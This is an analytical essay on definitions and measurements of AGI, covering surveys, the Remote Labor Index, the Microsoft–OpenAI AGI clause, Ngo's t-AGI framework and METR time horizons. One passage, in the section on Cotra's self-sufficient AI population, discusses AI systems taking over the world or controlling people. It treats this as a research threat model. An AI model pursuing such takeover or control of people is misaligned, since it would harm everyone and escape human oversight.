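The word "outperform" in the charter leaves open whether a system must do the work in practice or only show that it could. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and point out that some apparent disagreement about dates arises because forecasters are predicting different items on this list.

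Evidence for a definition based on deployment has to come from employment and spending, and Aguilera Briones found that evidence lacking. It also arrives slowly and is hard to interpret, since firms cut jobs for many reasons. If the definition is based on capability, someone has to design a test that resembles real employment closely enough.

In early 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball thought that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed because the model could not yet do some useful cognitive work that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She attributed this partly to weaknesses in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, which matter more on open-ended projects than on single tasks. One such failure cannot refute a claim about "most"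 work, but if those weaknesses affect nearly every job that lasts longer than a day, they could keep a system from meeting the definition.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes his "Turing-AGI Test". A person or an AI system gets a computer with an internet connection, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then answering calls, with feedback along the way. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The work is not disclosed in advance, because Ng thinks developers end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of questions.

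Ng's test measures learning at work, which a set of separate questions would miss. But its result depends heavily on which job the judge chooses. A judge who chooses call-centre work finds out only how well the system does that work, and Ng does not specify how many kinds of job a system must succeed at to count as AGI. If enough judges chose jobs at random, weighted by the jobs' wages, the test would come close to measuring the charter definition, at least for remote work.

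### How wording moves forecasts

Surveys of AI researchers show how much a small difference in wording can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

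| | Survey of 2022 | Survey of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI: 50% chance by | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor: 50% chance by | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2023 date for full automation of labor is 69 years later than the date for HLMI, but full automation in the survey's sense should arrive no later than HLMI. An occupation consists of tasks, or is itself one large task, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation that way too.

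Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. This fits poorly with the survey's definition, which requires only that machines *could* be built to do the work. Respondents were also instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some may have considered adoption anyway, because "full automation of labor" suggests a world without jobs. The questions leading up to the two milestones also differed. Respondents considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before giving a date for all of them, and it's easier to think of obstacles to replacing a surgeon than obstacles to doing "every task". Grace and colleagues did not know what accounted for the gap.

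Whatever the cause, the same survey can support a headline date of 2047 or 2116. That 69-year gap is about five times the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about a single definition in different ways can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. They conclude that the direction of change is robust but the precise dates are not. This seems right, because wording cannot explain a shift between two surveys that use the same wording.

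In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

Unlike the charter, this wording specifies whom AI is compared with and excludes manual jobs, so forecasters don't have to predict progress in robotics. The word "every" still makes it strict, because falling short in one occupation, perhaps psychotherapy or diplomacy, would delay the milestone even if AI had surpassed professionals in all the others. The panel's dates are therefore compatible with a much earlier date for "most" non-physical work.

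The panel also assumed in its answers that the milestone would arrive this century. Someone who thinks it has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and who names 2050 as the middle year on that assumption, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Without the assumption, they would give a later year, or none, for when the chance reaches 50%. Quoting 2050 next to the HLMI date of 2047 may therefore make the two groups look more alike than they are.

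### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses work that clients paid for to measure ability. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built it from 240 projects, most of which came from experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. Each project consists of the client's brief, any files the freelancer received, and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects include architectural drawings, product design, animated video, audio production and small computer games. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that required discussion with the client or a team, and work whose results an evaluator could not inspect on a computer.

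The freelancers reported how long each project took and what it cost. The average was about 29 hours and $630, and the median was 11.5 hours and $200. A few projects that took more than a hundred hours or cost thousands of dollars raised the averages. Dividing the average price by the average time gives about $22 an hour.

For each project, three human evaluators compare the AI system's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's files as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best agent in October 2025, Manus, reached 2.5%. Others delivered corrupt or incomplete files, or visibly amateur work. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

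The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is very strong evidence that AI agents can now complete whole commissioned projects, because passing requires a finished product and not just a correct answer. But 41.3% is still not "most", even of this set of projects. The automation rate also counts a $20 project and a $5,000 project equally. In the original test, Manus earned less than $2,000 of the roughly $144,000 on offer, which is a little over 1% by value and about half its automation rate. Manus did better at the cheaper work, as in the invented economy, so 41.3% of projects may also be considerably less than 41.3% of the money.

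The choice of projects limits what the index can establish about AGI. Freelance clients buy self-contained work that they can describe in a brief, and the index excludes projects that involve negotiating with people and responding to what they want, which often takes up much of an employee's week. On the other hand, the index contains a lot of visual and audio work, at which language models have been relatively weak, so it may underestimate them on office tasks that consist mainly of text. The results also depend on the standard of judgement. A client who accepts one file has a lower standard than an employer who relies on someone's work every week. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI applied a stricter standard, grading models by what it expects of its own staff.

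Unlike a definition based on current wages, the index uses projects and prices from a particular period. This is a clear advantage because a later fall in the price of video editing does not reduce a system's score for editing video.

### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights only to what OpenAI called "pre-AGI" technology. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that those rights would become void once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to The Information, a technology news outlet, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Leaving the term vague did little harm to either side while nobody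 expected AGI to be achieved.

The wording of OpenAI's charter was too vague once the technology became valuable. OpenAI and Microsoft made a new, unpublished agreement in 2023. The Information saw documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and reported that AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could earn the total profit that its first backers, including Microsoft, were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to the charter's standard of outperforming people at most valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

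Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but it doesn't measure intelligence. If five companies built equally capable systems that could do any job, competition might push prices down until none of them earned $100 billion. A company that gave such a system away would earn nothing from it, while a firm with a monopoly on one narrow but very useful program could easily pass the threshold. The figure makes sense only as a term in a contract, where it protected early investors from losing their rights before the technology could earn them their full return. Applying it would still have required judgement, because the test was the *ability* to generate the profits, and somebody would have had to forecast OpenAI's earnings before declaring AGI.

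By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed over whether AGI was near. OODA Loop, a technology news site, summarised a report that OpenAI's executives, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Both views may have been sincere, but each also suited the company whose leader held it. An early declaration would have freed OpenAI from its obligations, and Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. Fortune reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI and that Microsoft worried about a premature announcement. A Reuters column, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, called a contractual dispute almost inevitable, given the opaque agreement and the amount of money at stake.

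The companies have since changed the terms twice.

| Period | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What would have followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's new technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, subject to confirmation by an expert panel | Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights would have ended |
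| Since April 2026 | The announced terms give nobody this role | The payments and the licence would continue to fixed dates |

According to OpenAI (2025), the October 2025 agreement let Microsoft keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. The panel could only check a declaration OpenAI had already made, so it could reject a premature declaration but could not force OpenAI to make one. Early declaration was the main danger, given what each company stood to gain, and an outside check was a sensible remedy.

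The reliability of the panel's check depended on the standard it applied. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* noted that the companies had published neither the panel's criteria nor its membership. It also recalled that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" and that Nadella had dismissed claims of an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Independent experts would have had no conflict of interest, but if their instructions contained only the charter's phrase, they would still have had to decide what "most" referred to and which year's economy to use.

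In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. The terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 no longer tie the payments or the licence to AGI. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies, which is hard to dispute for the payments and the licence, though the full contract is not public. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that Altman's new statement of principles, also from April, puts less weight on AGI than OpenAI's charter did.

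Amazon's investment in OpenAI may include a similar clause. *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or sold shares to the public. GeekWire, a technology news site, found in the filings that a "Mandatory Funding Event" could force Amazon to pay within five business days, but the definition of that event is redacted. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) reported in August that Amazon had paid the full amount. The payment doesn't show that OpenAI reached any milestone, because Amazon could also buy the remaining shares whenever it wanted.

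Aguilera Briones argues that a definition from someone who profits by it is not false for that reason, but is less suitable as a public standard, just as people would distrust a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The Microsoft clause supports this and suggests that vagueness is a problem too. Two companies with excellent lawyers and a strong interest in getting it right tried the charter's phrase, a profit threshold and a panel of experts, then settled on calendar dates. Dates have nothing to do with AI, but neither company can change them by arguing about what intelligence is. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent, whether this was true no longer affected its payments to Microsoft. It could still affect OpenAI's reputation and share value, so ending the clause did not make the company a neutral judge.

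### Definitions by effect

Some researchers define the important threshold by AI's effect on the world rather than by comparing AI with workers. The best-known term of this kind is *transformative AI*, which Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, introduced in 2016. It means AI that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a 2020 draft on forecasting, Cotra made the idea more measurable by describing the change as a roughly tenfold rise in the world economy's growth rate, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. This would shorten the time the economy takes to double from about 28 years (at 2.5% growth) to about three (at 25%).

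Either transformative AI or AGI could exist without the other. A collection of narrow systems that designed new materials, medicines and power plants might transform the economy even if none of them could do an ordinary office job. A system that could do every job might change little if it cost more than the people it replaced, or if governments prohibited its use. People planning for the effects of AI will reasonably care more about those effects than about AI's abilities, but effects this large show up in economic statistics only after they have begun, which is too late for a warning. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners watch for earlier signs, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

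Cotra's newer proposal is a *self-sufficient AI population*. It consists of AI systems and the chips, factories, power stations and robots that sustain them, and the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra introduced it in early 2026 because people can agree on phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" while imagining very different systems. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, suggested a similar definition of AGI in 2025.

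To meet these conditions, the AIs would first have to avoid shutting down, which means operating robots that repair power lines, cooling equipment and buildings. They could make some additional copies of themselves by rewriting their software to run on less hardware, but only up to a limit. After that, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. To continue for centuries, they would have to make their own scientific discoveries so that they could replace scarce materials and survive rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

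The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI systems could run a power station but people still ran it, the population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage. AI companies and chip makers have strong reasons to automate their own production as soon as they can, and Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Someone who disagrees is disagreeing about the future, not just about the meaning of a word. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, and expects many people who say AGI has already arrived to find that forecast absurd.

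Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone to study whether AI systems could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, so self-sufficiency must come before that kind of takeover. Cotra acknowledges that it need not come before every kind, because AI systems might control people while still relying on their labour.

The milestone's main weakness as an operational definition is that nobody can run the test. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots and AI systems do most of the work, people still do a few jobs, and it is unclear whether those people could be replaced. Engineers could test parts of the claim by running a mine, a chip factory or a power station for a year with no people on site and recording every time someone had to step in. Each success would remove one reason to think that the AIs still needed people,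 but separate successes would not show that the whole production chain could repair itself. The milestone also implies little about any single system, since thousands of specialised programs could be self-sufficient together even if none of them could pass Nilsson's employment test alone.

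## Comparing AI with experts who have limited time

Definitions of AGI based on employment rarely specify how long a task the AI must be able to complete. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed using that length as the scale. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) defines a *t-AGI* as a system that outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when each expert has time *t* for the task. AGI then becomes a matter of degree, measured by the longest *t* at which a system still outperforms the experts.

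| Time *t* | Examples of tasks at which the system must win |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer a trivia question, recognise an object, tell whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text or video, look up a fact, blur an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sit an exam, write a short article, diagnose a patient, give a legal opinion |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal, develop an app, review a scientific paper |
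| 1 month | Found a startup, write an operating system, become proficient in a new field |
| 1 year | "Basically everything" |

Ngo places most tasks in white-collar jobs in the one-hour category. Whether a one-hour AGI could do such a job depends on how much of the work can't be split into separate one-hour tasks.

### How the definition works

Ngo uses the word "most" twice without giving a number for either. If both mean more than half, and testers compare the system with ten experts on each of 100 tasks, the system has to beat at least six of the ten experts on at least 51 of the tasks.

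Ngo compares AI with experts because laypeople have little experience of most tasks. Most people have never written a program, so "better than most humans at coding" is a very low standard. Morris and colleagues chose skilled adults for a similar reason. Ngo doubts that the exact threshold for an expert matters much. The term "expert" means little for one-second tasks such as recognising a chair, because nearly every adult is an expert at them.

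Ngo confirmed in the comments that the framework compares what AI can do in any amount of time with what humans can do in a bounded time. Taken literally, this has odd results, such as a program that tries ten billion combinations over a century beating a locksmith who has an hour to open the safe. Ngo suggests that a principled limit might be a share of the world's computing power, but expects it to matter little, because a system that can do a task at all can almost always do it with a negligible share. One commenter wanted to report the system's power consumption and running time next to *t*. That seems worthwhile for any system whose answers keep improving the longer it runs, because its *t* depends partly on how much its owner is willing to spend.

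Extra time also makes the experts better. A system might write a market analysis that beats what most analysts produce in an hour but not what they produce in a week, so it wins at *t* = 1 hour and loses at *t* = 1 week on the same assignment. If the tasks were the same at every *t*, a system that won at one hour would therefore also win at one minute. But Ngo's example tasks change with *t*, so a system might win on 80% of one-second tasks, 60% of one-minute tasks, 40% of one-hour tasks and 55% of one-day tasks. It would then be a one-day AGI but not a one-hour AGI. A commenter asked how to classify such uneven systems, and the definition has no rule for them. The safest convention would be to stop at the first *t* at which a system fails and call this one a one-minute AGI.

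### Why longer tasks should come later

A single number is a good summary only if AI systems gain abilities roughly in order of task length. Ngo offers several intuitions for expecting this.

Ngo thinks that staying coherent over long periods is very difficult, and that people still struggle with it even though evolution presumably selected for it strongly. Commenters disagreed about the evolutionary claim. One asked whether our ancestors ever needed to stay coherent for more than a day, and another answered that they had to plan months ahead to decide where to live and hunt. A third distinguished this kind of planning from complex abstract projects, which people may have been able to carry out for only about 50,000 years. If so, people may struggle with coherence because evolution has had too little time to improve it, and their difficulty may be weak evidence of how hard it is for a machine.

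The argument does not depend on evolution, because there is a more direct reason to expect machines to have trouble with long tasks. Ngo points out that the longer a language model works on something, the less its situation resembles anything in its training data. Its own small mistakes become part of the input it continues from. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects an error, it completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, a hundred steps about 37% of the time and a thousand steps almost never. A system that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better.

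In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute reported that two leading models completed 20–40% of computer tasks that take a person less than an hour, but none of those that take more than four hours. On the longer tasks the models made good initial plans, but then tested their work too little or failed to correct early mistakes. These results support the ordering within one kind of work, but it is harder to establish across all cognitive tasks.

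Ngo's other reasons are that training on long tasks takes more computation and that it takes more real time, so developers collect less data. In 30 days of continuous practice, a system can make about 43,000 attempts at one-minute tasks but only one attempt at a 30-day task. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* describes a related problem, that research slows down as longer tasks make training runs longer.

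This reasoning is strongest when outside events determine how long a task takes, as when a startup has to wait for customers. But *t* measures the human's time. If an AI system needs only an hour to write software that takes a person a month, it can practise on hundreds of such projects a month.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked at OpenAI at the time, questioned how much practice on long tasks a system needs. He expected that developers could train mostly on shorter tasks and then add a little training on longer ones. In the comments, he said this was the source of his disagreement with Ajeya Cotra and others about how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. He put their figure at around 10³⁶ arithmetic operations and his own at around 10²⁹, which is ten million times lower. Six months later, in a November 2023 dialogue with habryka, he still doubted the importance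 of long-horizon training. If Kokotajlo is right, systems may still master short tasks before long ones, but the long ones could follow quickly.

### Tasks of the same length

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the most persistent objection in the comments. He argued that the kind of work a person does in a month matters a great deal. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, might both take a month. Byrnes expected AI to be able to summarise the book soon, because it can work on many chapters in parallel. But he thought that without new algorithms, the lidar research would be "forever beyond LLMs" (large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT).

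Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once. He claimed only that it would master them closer together in time than someone without the framework would expect. He also disputed the example of summarizing a book, saying that AI would soon produce a passable summary but would take significantly longer to beat the one a median expert could write in a month, because the expert would use the time to explore how the book's ideas connect.

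Ngo's reply answers the book example by insisting on quality. This is a fair reading of his definition, which requires the system to beat experts and not merely to finish, but it makes the framework harder to test. "Closer than you would otherwise expect" can't be checked until somebody states what they would otherwise expect. If AI managed half of all one-month tasks in 2027 and the rest between 2028 and 2040, a supporter could call that close together and a critic could call it scattered. A weaker version of Byrnes's objection therefore still holds, because length may be a useful predictor of difficulty on average but a poor guide to any particular task.

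### What an expert already knows

Byrnes also objects that the time limit doesn't count the years an expert has already spent learning. The physicist Ed Witten, for example, could draw on intuitions built up over many years to answer in one second many string theory questions that were far beyond the AI of 2023. These questions count as one-second tasks, but a one-second AGI could not answer them.

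Byrnes gave a similar example from his own work, when he spent a month or two puzzling over the design of an unusual lidar. Afterwards, if someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list the good and bad consequences, even if nobody had raised the idea before. In his view, the important ability was the one he had used during those weeks, rather than the one he used in the second before answering.

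He proposed that the human in the comparison should start out knowing only things that people have written several times on the internet. He also said he would rather use the number of months of training a person would need to do the task, a measure adapted from a book by the productivity writer Cal Newport. For AI, the trainee would be someone who had read the entire internet. Ngo answered that this measure fails on tasks that need no training. A recent graduate could already finish a long video game or spend a month planning an event, and the AI of 2023 could do neither.

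Ngo's main reply was that Byrnes had chosen the wrong task. If the task is a month of original lidar research, the framework predicts that it requires a one-month AGI. If the task is to answer the specific questions that one expert has been studying, Ngo thought the comparison was unfair, and on lidar in general the model would know plenty that the expert did not. Byrnes suggested asking Witten to pose a question that no AI could answer and then answer it himself, so that no outside critic would choose the question. Ngo replied that an AI could equally pose a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes thought this was cheating, because extra time would not help AI at the time answer Witten's question, while a human might eventually answer the AI's. Ngo responded that this asymmetry was the whole point of the framework.

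Ngo's reply addresses the Witten example, because a system can fail a few questions in string theory and still meet a definition that requires success on "most" tasks. The reply is weaker against the lidar example, because much ordinary work consists of quick judgements about something the worker has known for months, such as whether a particular client will accept a delay or which part of an old program is likely to break. If testers weight tasks by how often people do them at work, such judgements may be common enough to decide whether the system wins at "most" short tasks.

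The objection also shows that the definition is incomplete, because the time an expert needs to answer a question depends on what that expert already knows. Byrnes can answer the question about the laser in a second, but an equally able optical engineer who has never seen the device might need weeks to reach the same understanding. A usable version of t-AGI has to specify what the expert has learned before the timing starts, and the AI system has to get the same documents or the same weeks of preparation.

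### Can long projects be split?

Ngo's scale stops at one year because he thinks a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything. Some projects take much longer, and Ngo gives the example of Andrew Wiles, who worked for about seven years on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But Ngo thinks people can almost always divide such projects into parts that do not require knowledge of the whole, though that knowledge often helps.

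This is plausible for a large piece of software, which its designers divide into parts so that different people can write them. It is much less plausible for Fermat's Last Theorem. A mathematician can now study the finished proof one lemma at a time, but in 1986 nobody knew which lemmas the proof would need. One reader of Ngo's post objected that finding the right division is often the hard part of mathematics. The same reader thought that undergraduate-level reasoning at enormous speed might match what a mathematician achieves in a year, but doubted that it would match what one achieves in fifty.

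Ngo could respond that choosing how to divide the project is itself a task, and that a one-year AGI would do it better than an expert could in a year. This response would work if a year is long enough to find a good division. The hardest problems may take longer, because people discover that a division is wrong only by spending years on its parts.

Another commenter objected that acquiring expertise takes longer than a year; learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon takes many. An AI that could do every existing profession but couldn't learn a new one would still leave work for people. Ngo did not reply to this comment. The definition partly addresses the objection, because it compares the system with experts who are already trained and allows the AI to be trained beforehand too. The framework also requires a one-month AGI to become proficient in new fields. But proficiency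 after a month falls far short of the expertise gained in ten years, so the objection still applies to professions that don't yet exist and therefore have no training data.

Both objections depend on what can be passed from one stage of a project to the next. Suppose a new person takes over a ten-year project every twelve months and needs two months to catch up. Each person contributes ten months of progress, so the project takes twelve years instead of ten. If catching up takes a full year, the project stops advancing. A long project can therefore be split into one-year parts only if each successor can absorb the earlier work in well under a year.

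An AI system can read its predecessor's notes in minutes, but reading may not give it the understanding that the predecessor gained by doing the work. Epoch AI notes that current language models retain little memory across long chats or separate sessions, and suggests that much longer context windows might let them keep learning. At about 40,000 tokens a day (a token is roughly three quarters of a word), three years of a person's reading and thinking come to 44 million tokens. Several models could take in one million tokens at once in 2025, and Epoch AI put the growth in context length at thirtyfold a year, so capacity may not be an obstacle for long. Byrnes argues that more capacity isn't enough, because a model can do things with knowledge stored in its parameters that it cannot do with text it has merely been given. In his view, no amount of text would turn GPT-2 into its much more capable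 successor, GPT-3.

The claim that long projects can be split is the least supported step in Ngo's argument. Without it, a one-year AGI could still do nearly all the work people are paid for, but saying it could do "basically everything" would be an overstatement.

### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

Ngo listed ten things that he thought neural networks would more likely than not do by the end of 2025, and four that the best humans would still do better. He based these predictions mostly on intuition, informed by the framework. A forecaster who gives each of ten predictions a 60% chance should expect about four to fail, so a few misses would not discredit the list.

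One prediction was that AI would do better than most peer reviewers, the researchers who assess papers before publication. Traders gave this a 73% chance in August 2025 on Manifold's play-money market *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*. Ngo had suggested two tests. Senior reviewers could rate anonymous reviews for helpfulness, or an experimenter could check whether AI or human reviews better helped a reader find a known flaw. The market's creator regarded a 2024 paper as strong evidence for AI, but the paper did not compare how often people and AI caught mistakes. The standard for AI to beat was also low, because some reviewers at leading conferences comment so vaguely that they may have read only the first page.

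One trader argued that helpfulness on a typical paper is the wrong measure. An airport scanner that always reports "no bomb" is right almost every time but useless, and much of peer review's value likewise comes from catching serious hidden flaws in a few papers. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave AI reviews to all 22,977 main-track submissions for 2026, which shows that its organisers found them worth trying. The prediction was probably right about the typical review but remained unproven for detecting serious errors.

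Ngo also predicted coherent twenty-minute films, then lowered the figure to five minutes. In October, the AI International Film Festival (2025) gave Best Picture to the six-minute *Last Call Before A.G.I*, which it credited to the film-maker Matt Zien. Short of the Week, a website about short films, reported from another AI film festival that the quality of the films had grown to match its ambitions. The prediction came true if a person may direct the work, but Zien's film is not evidence that a system could make one alone.

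The most clearly wrong prediction was that AI would beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. One counterexample is enough to make this false, and several are easy to find because GPT-5 lacks long-term memory storage. The prediction would have been much closer to the truth if it had said "most computer tasks" instead of "any computer task".

Ngo's two predictions about what AI would not yet do were more accurate, and both held for 2025. The first was that the best humans would still be ahead at carrying out a plan over several days. The near-total failure of AI agents on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 fits this, since many of its projects had taken freelancers more than a working day. The second was that people would remain ahead at scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems. Another forecaster predicted that an OpenAI model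 would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, in 2025, and Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* marks that prediction as false.

Taylor found that most of the forecasts for 2025 that she checked had overestimated AI, perhaps because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish predictions. She did not grade Ngo's list, but its clearest error was also an overestimate.

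The results don't fit well with the idea that AI masters tasks in order of length. Reviewing a paper is a one-day task on Ngo's scale, and a six-minute film can take a crew weeks. AI came close to the standard on both while it still failed at some tasks that take people minutes or seconds. These cases don't refute the framework, because a t-AGI needs to outperform experts on only most short tasks and can still fail at many. But they show that a system's *t* is little help in predicting which tasks it will fail.

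### How fast *t* grows

In reply to a question from Kokotajlo, Ngo guessed that AI was then at one second and that *t* might grow tenfold every 1.5 years, so that in six or seven years AI would stay coherent over several days. He called the guess "very haphazard" and said careful case studies might persuade him to double or halve the 1.5 years. Kokotajlo responded with a table of both their forecasts. He had reconstructed Ngo's column himself and marked it with a question mark.

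| Year | Ngo's guess, as Kokotajlo read it | Kokotajlo's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| 2024 | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2025 | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 2026 | 100 seconds | 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) |
| 2027 | 500 seconds | Infinity ("singularity") |
| 2029 | 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) | |
| 2032 | 1,000,000 seconds (278 hours) | |

At Ngo's rate, *t* grows by a factor of about 4.6 a year and would reach a working year of 2,000 hours, or 7.2 million seconds, in about 2033. If each tenfold increase took half as long, the date would be 2028, and if it took twice as long, about 2044.

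Kokotajlo expected each year's growth to be faster than the last, for two reasons. He thought systems that had become very good at 2,000-second tasks would generalise to much longer ones with only a little more scaling and tuning. He also expected them to automate a large part of AI research, which would speed up each later increase. His numbers were for systems that could do "pretty much all" relevant intellectual tasks of a given length, a stricter standard than Ngo's "most".

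The two forecasts were hard to tell apart for years, because they differ by at most a factor of five until 2025. Kokotajlo regretted that they would diverge strongly only when it was "pretty much too late". The uncertainty about the starting point is larger, since Ngo's post describes the systems of 2023 as one-second AGIs that were close to being one-minute AGIs. Starting the same growth from one minute instead of one second brings every date forward by 2.7 years. This explains how Ngo could write in the post that one-hour AGI was "a couple of years off", while his guess in the comments implies 2028.

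Nobody has measured *t* across most cognitive tasks, so neither column has a definite score. An undated explainer, *What is the t-AGI framework?*, says that the systems of mid-2025 had reached one minute and were close to one hour, which is well above both guesses for that year. It also cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, or increases tenfold in just under two years. Ngo called his guess haphazard, but it amounts to a doubling every five and a half months, which is close to METR's figure. METR measured mostly software tasks, though, so its trend may not hold for *t*.

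Kokotajlo later became less confident about his dates. According to a reader's comment under *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, he noticed in late 2025 that growth had probably returned to doubling every seven months. Taylor quotes him as expecting strong AGI in five to ten years, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported in January that he was rethinking his timeline. But even his 33-minute figure for 2026 looks low for some kinds of work. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 could match freelancers on about two fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the median project takes more than twenty times that long.

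## How the human time of tasks is turned into a measurement

METR has measured something similar to Ngo's *t* since March 2025, though nobody has measured *t* itself. METR calls its measure the time horizon, which is the human time of the tasks at which METR predicts an AI system will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

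*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what AI benchmark scores meant in the real world. A score of 70% on a programming test may reflect a strong model or an easy test, and the test can no longer distinguish models once they all score close to 100%. Hours of human work are a more familiar unit, and they can be used to compare models of very different ability as long as the testers have tasks of the right length.

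Length seems to be a large part of what makes a task hard for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether models succeeded at it. AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step, much as Ngo had expected.

### From tasks to a curve

METR first chooses tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems; HCAST, a larger collection of software tasks; and a set of 66 shorter tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of them involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives the example of speeding up a Python program by running it on a graphics processor,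 a task that takes a specialist about eight hours.

Each task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where every repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier repairs. By this rule, if a reader can summarise a 10,000-page book one chapter at a time, as Byrnes imagined, summarising it counts as many short tasks.

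METR then pays professionals to do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible.

The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If three people finish in one, two and eight hours, the product is 16 and its cube root is about 2.5 hours. The ordinary average would be 3.7 hours, because the slowest person affects it more. A fourth person who gives up after ten hours isn't counted. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that leaving out failed attempts affects the horizons much more than their rate of growth. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses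 an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

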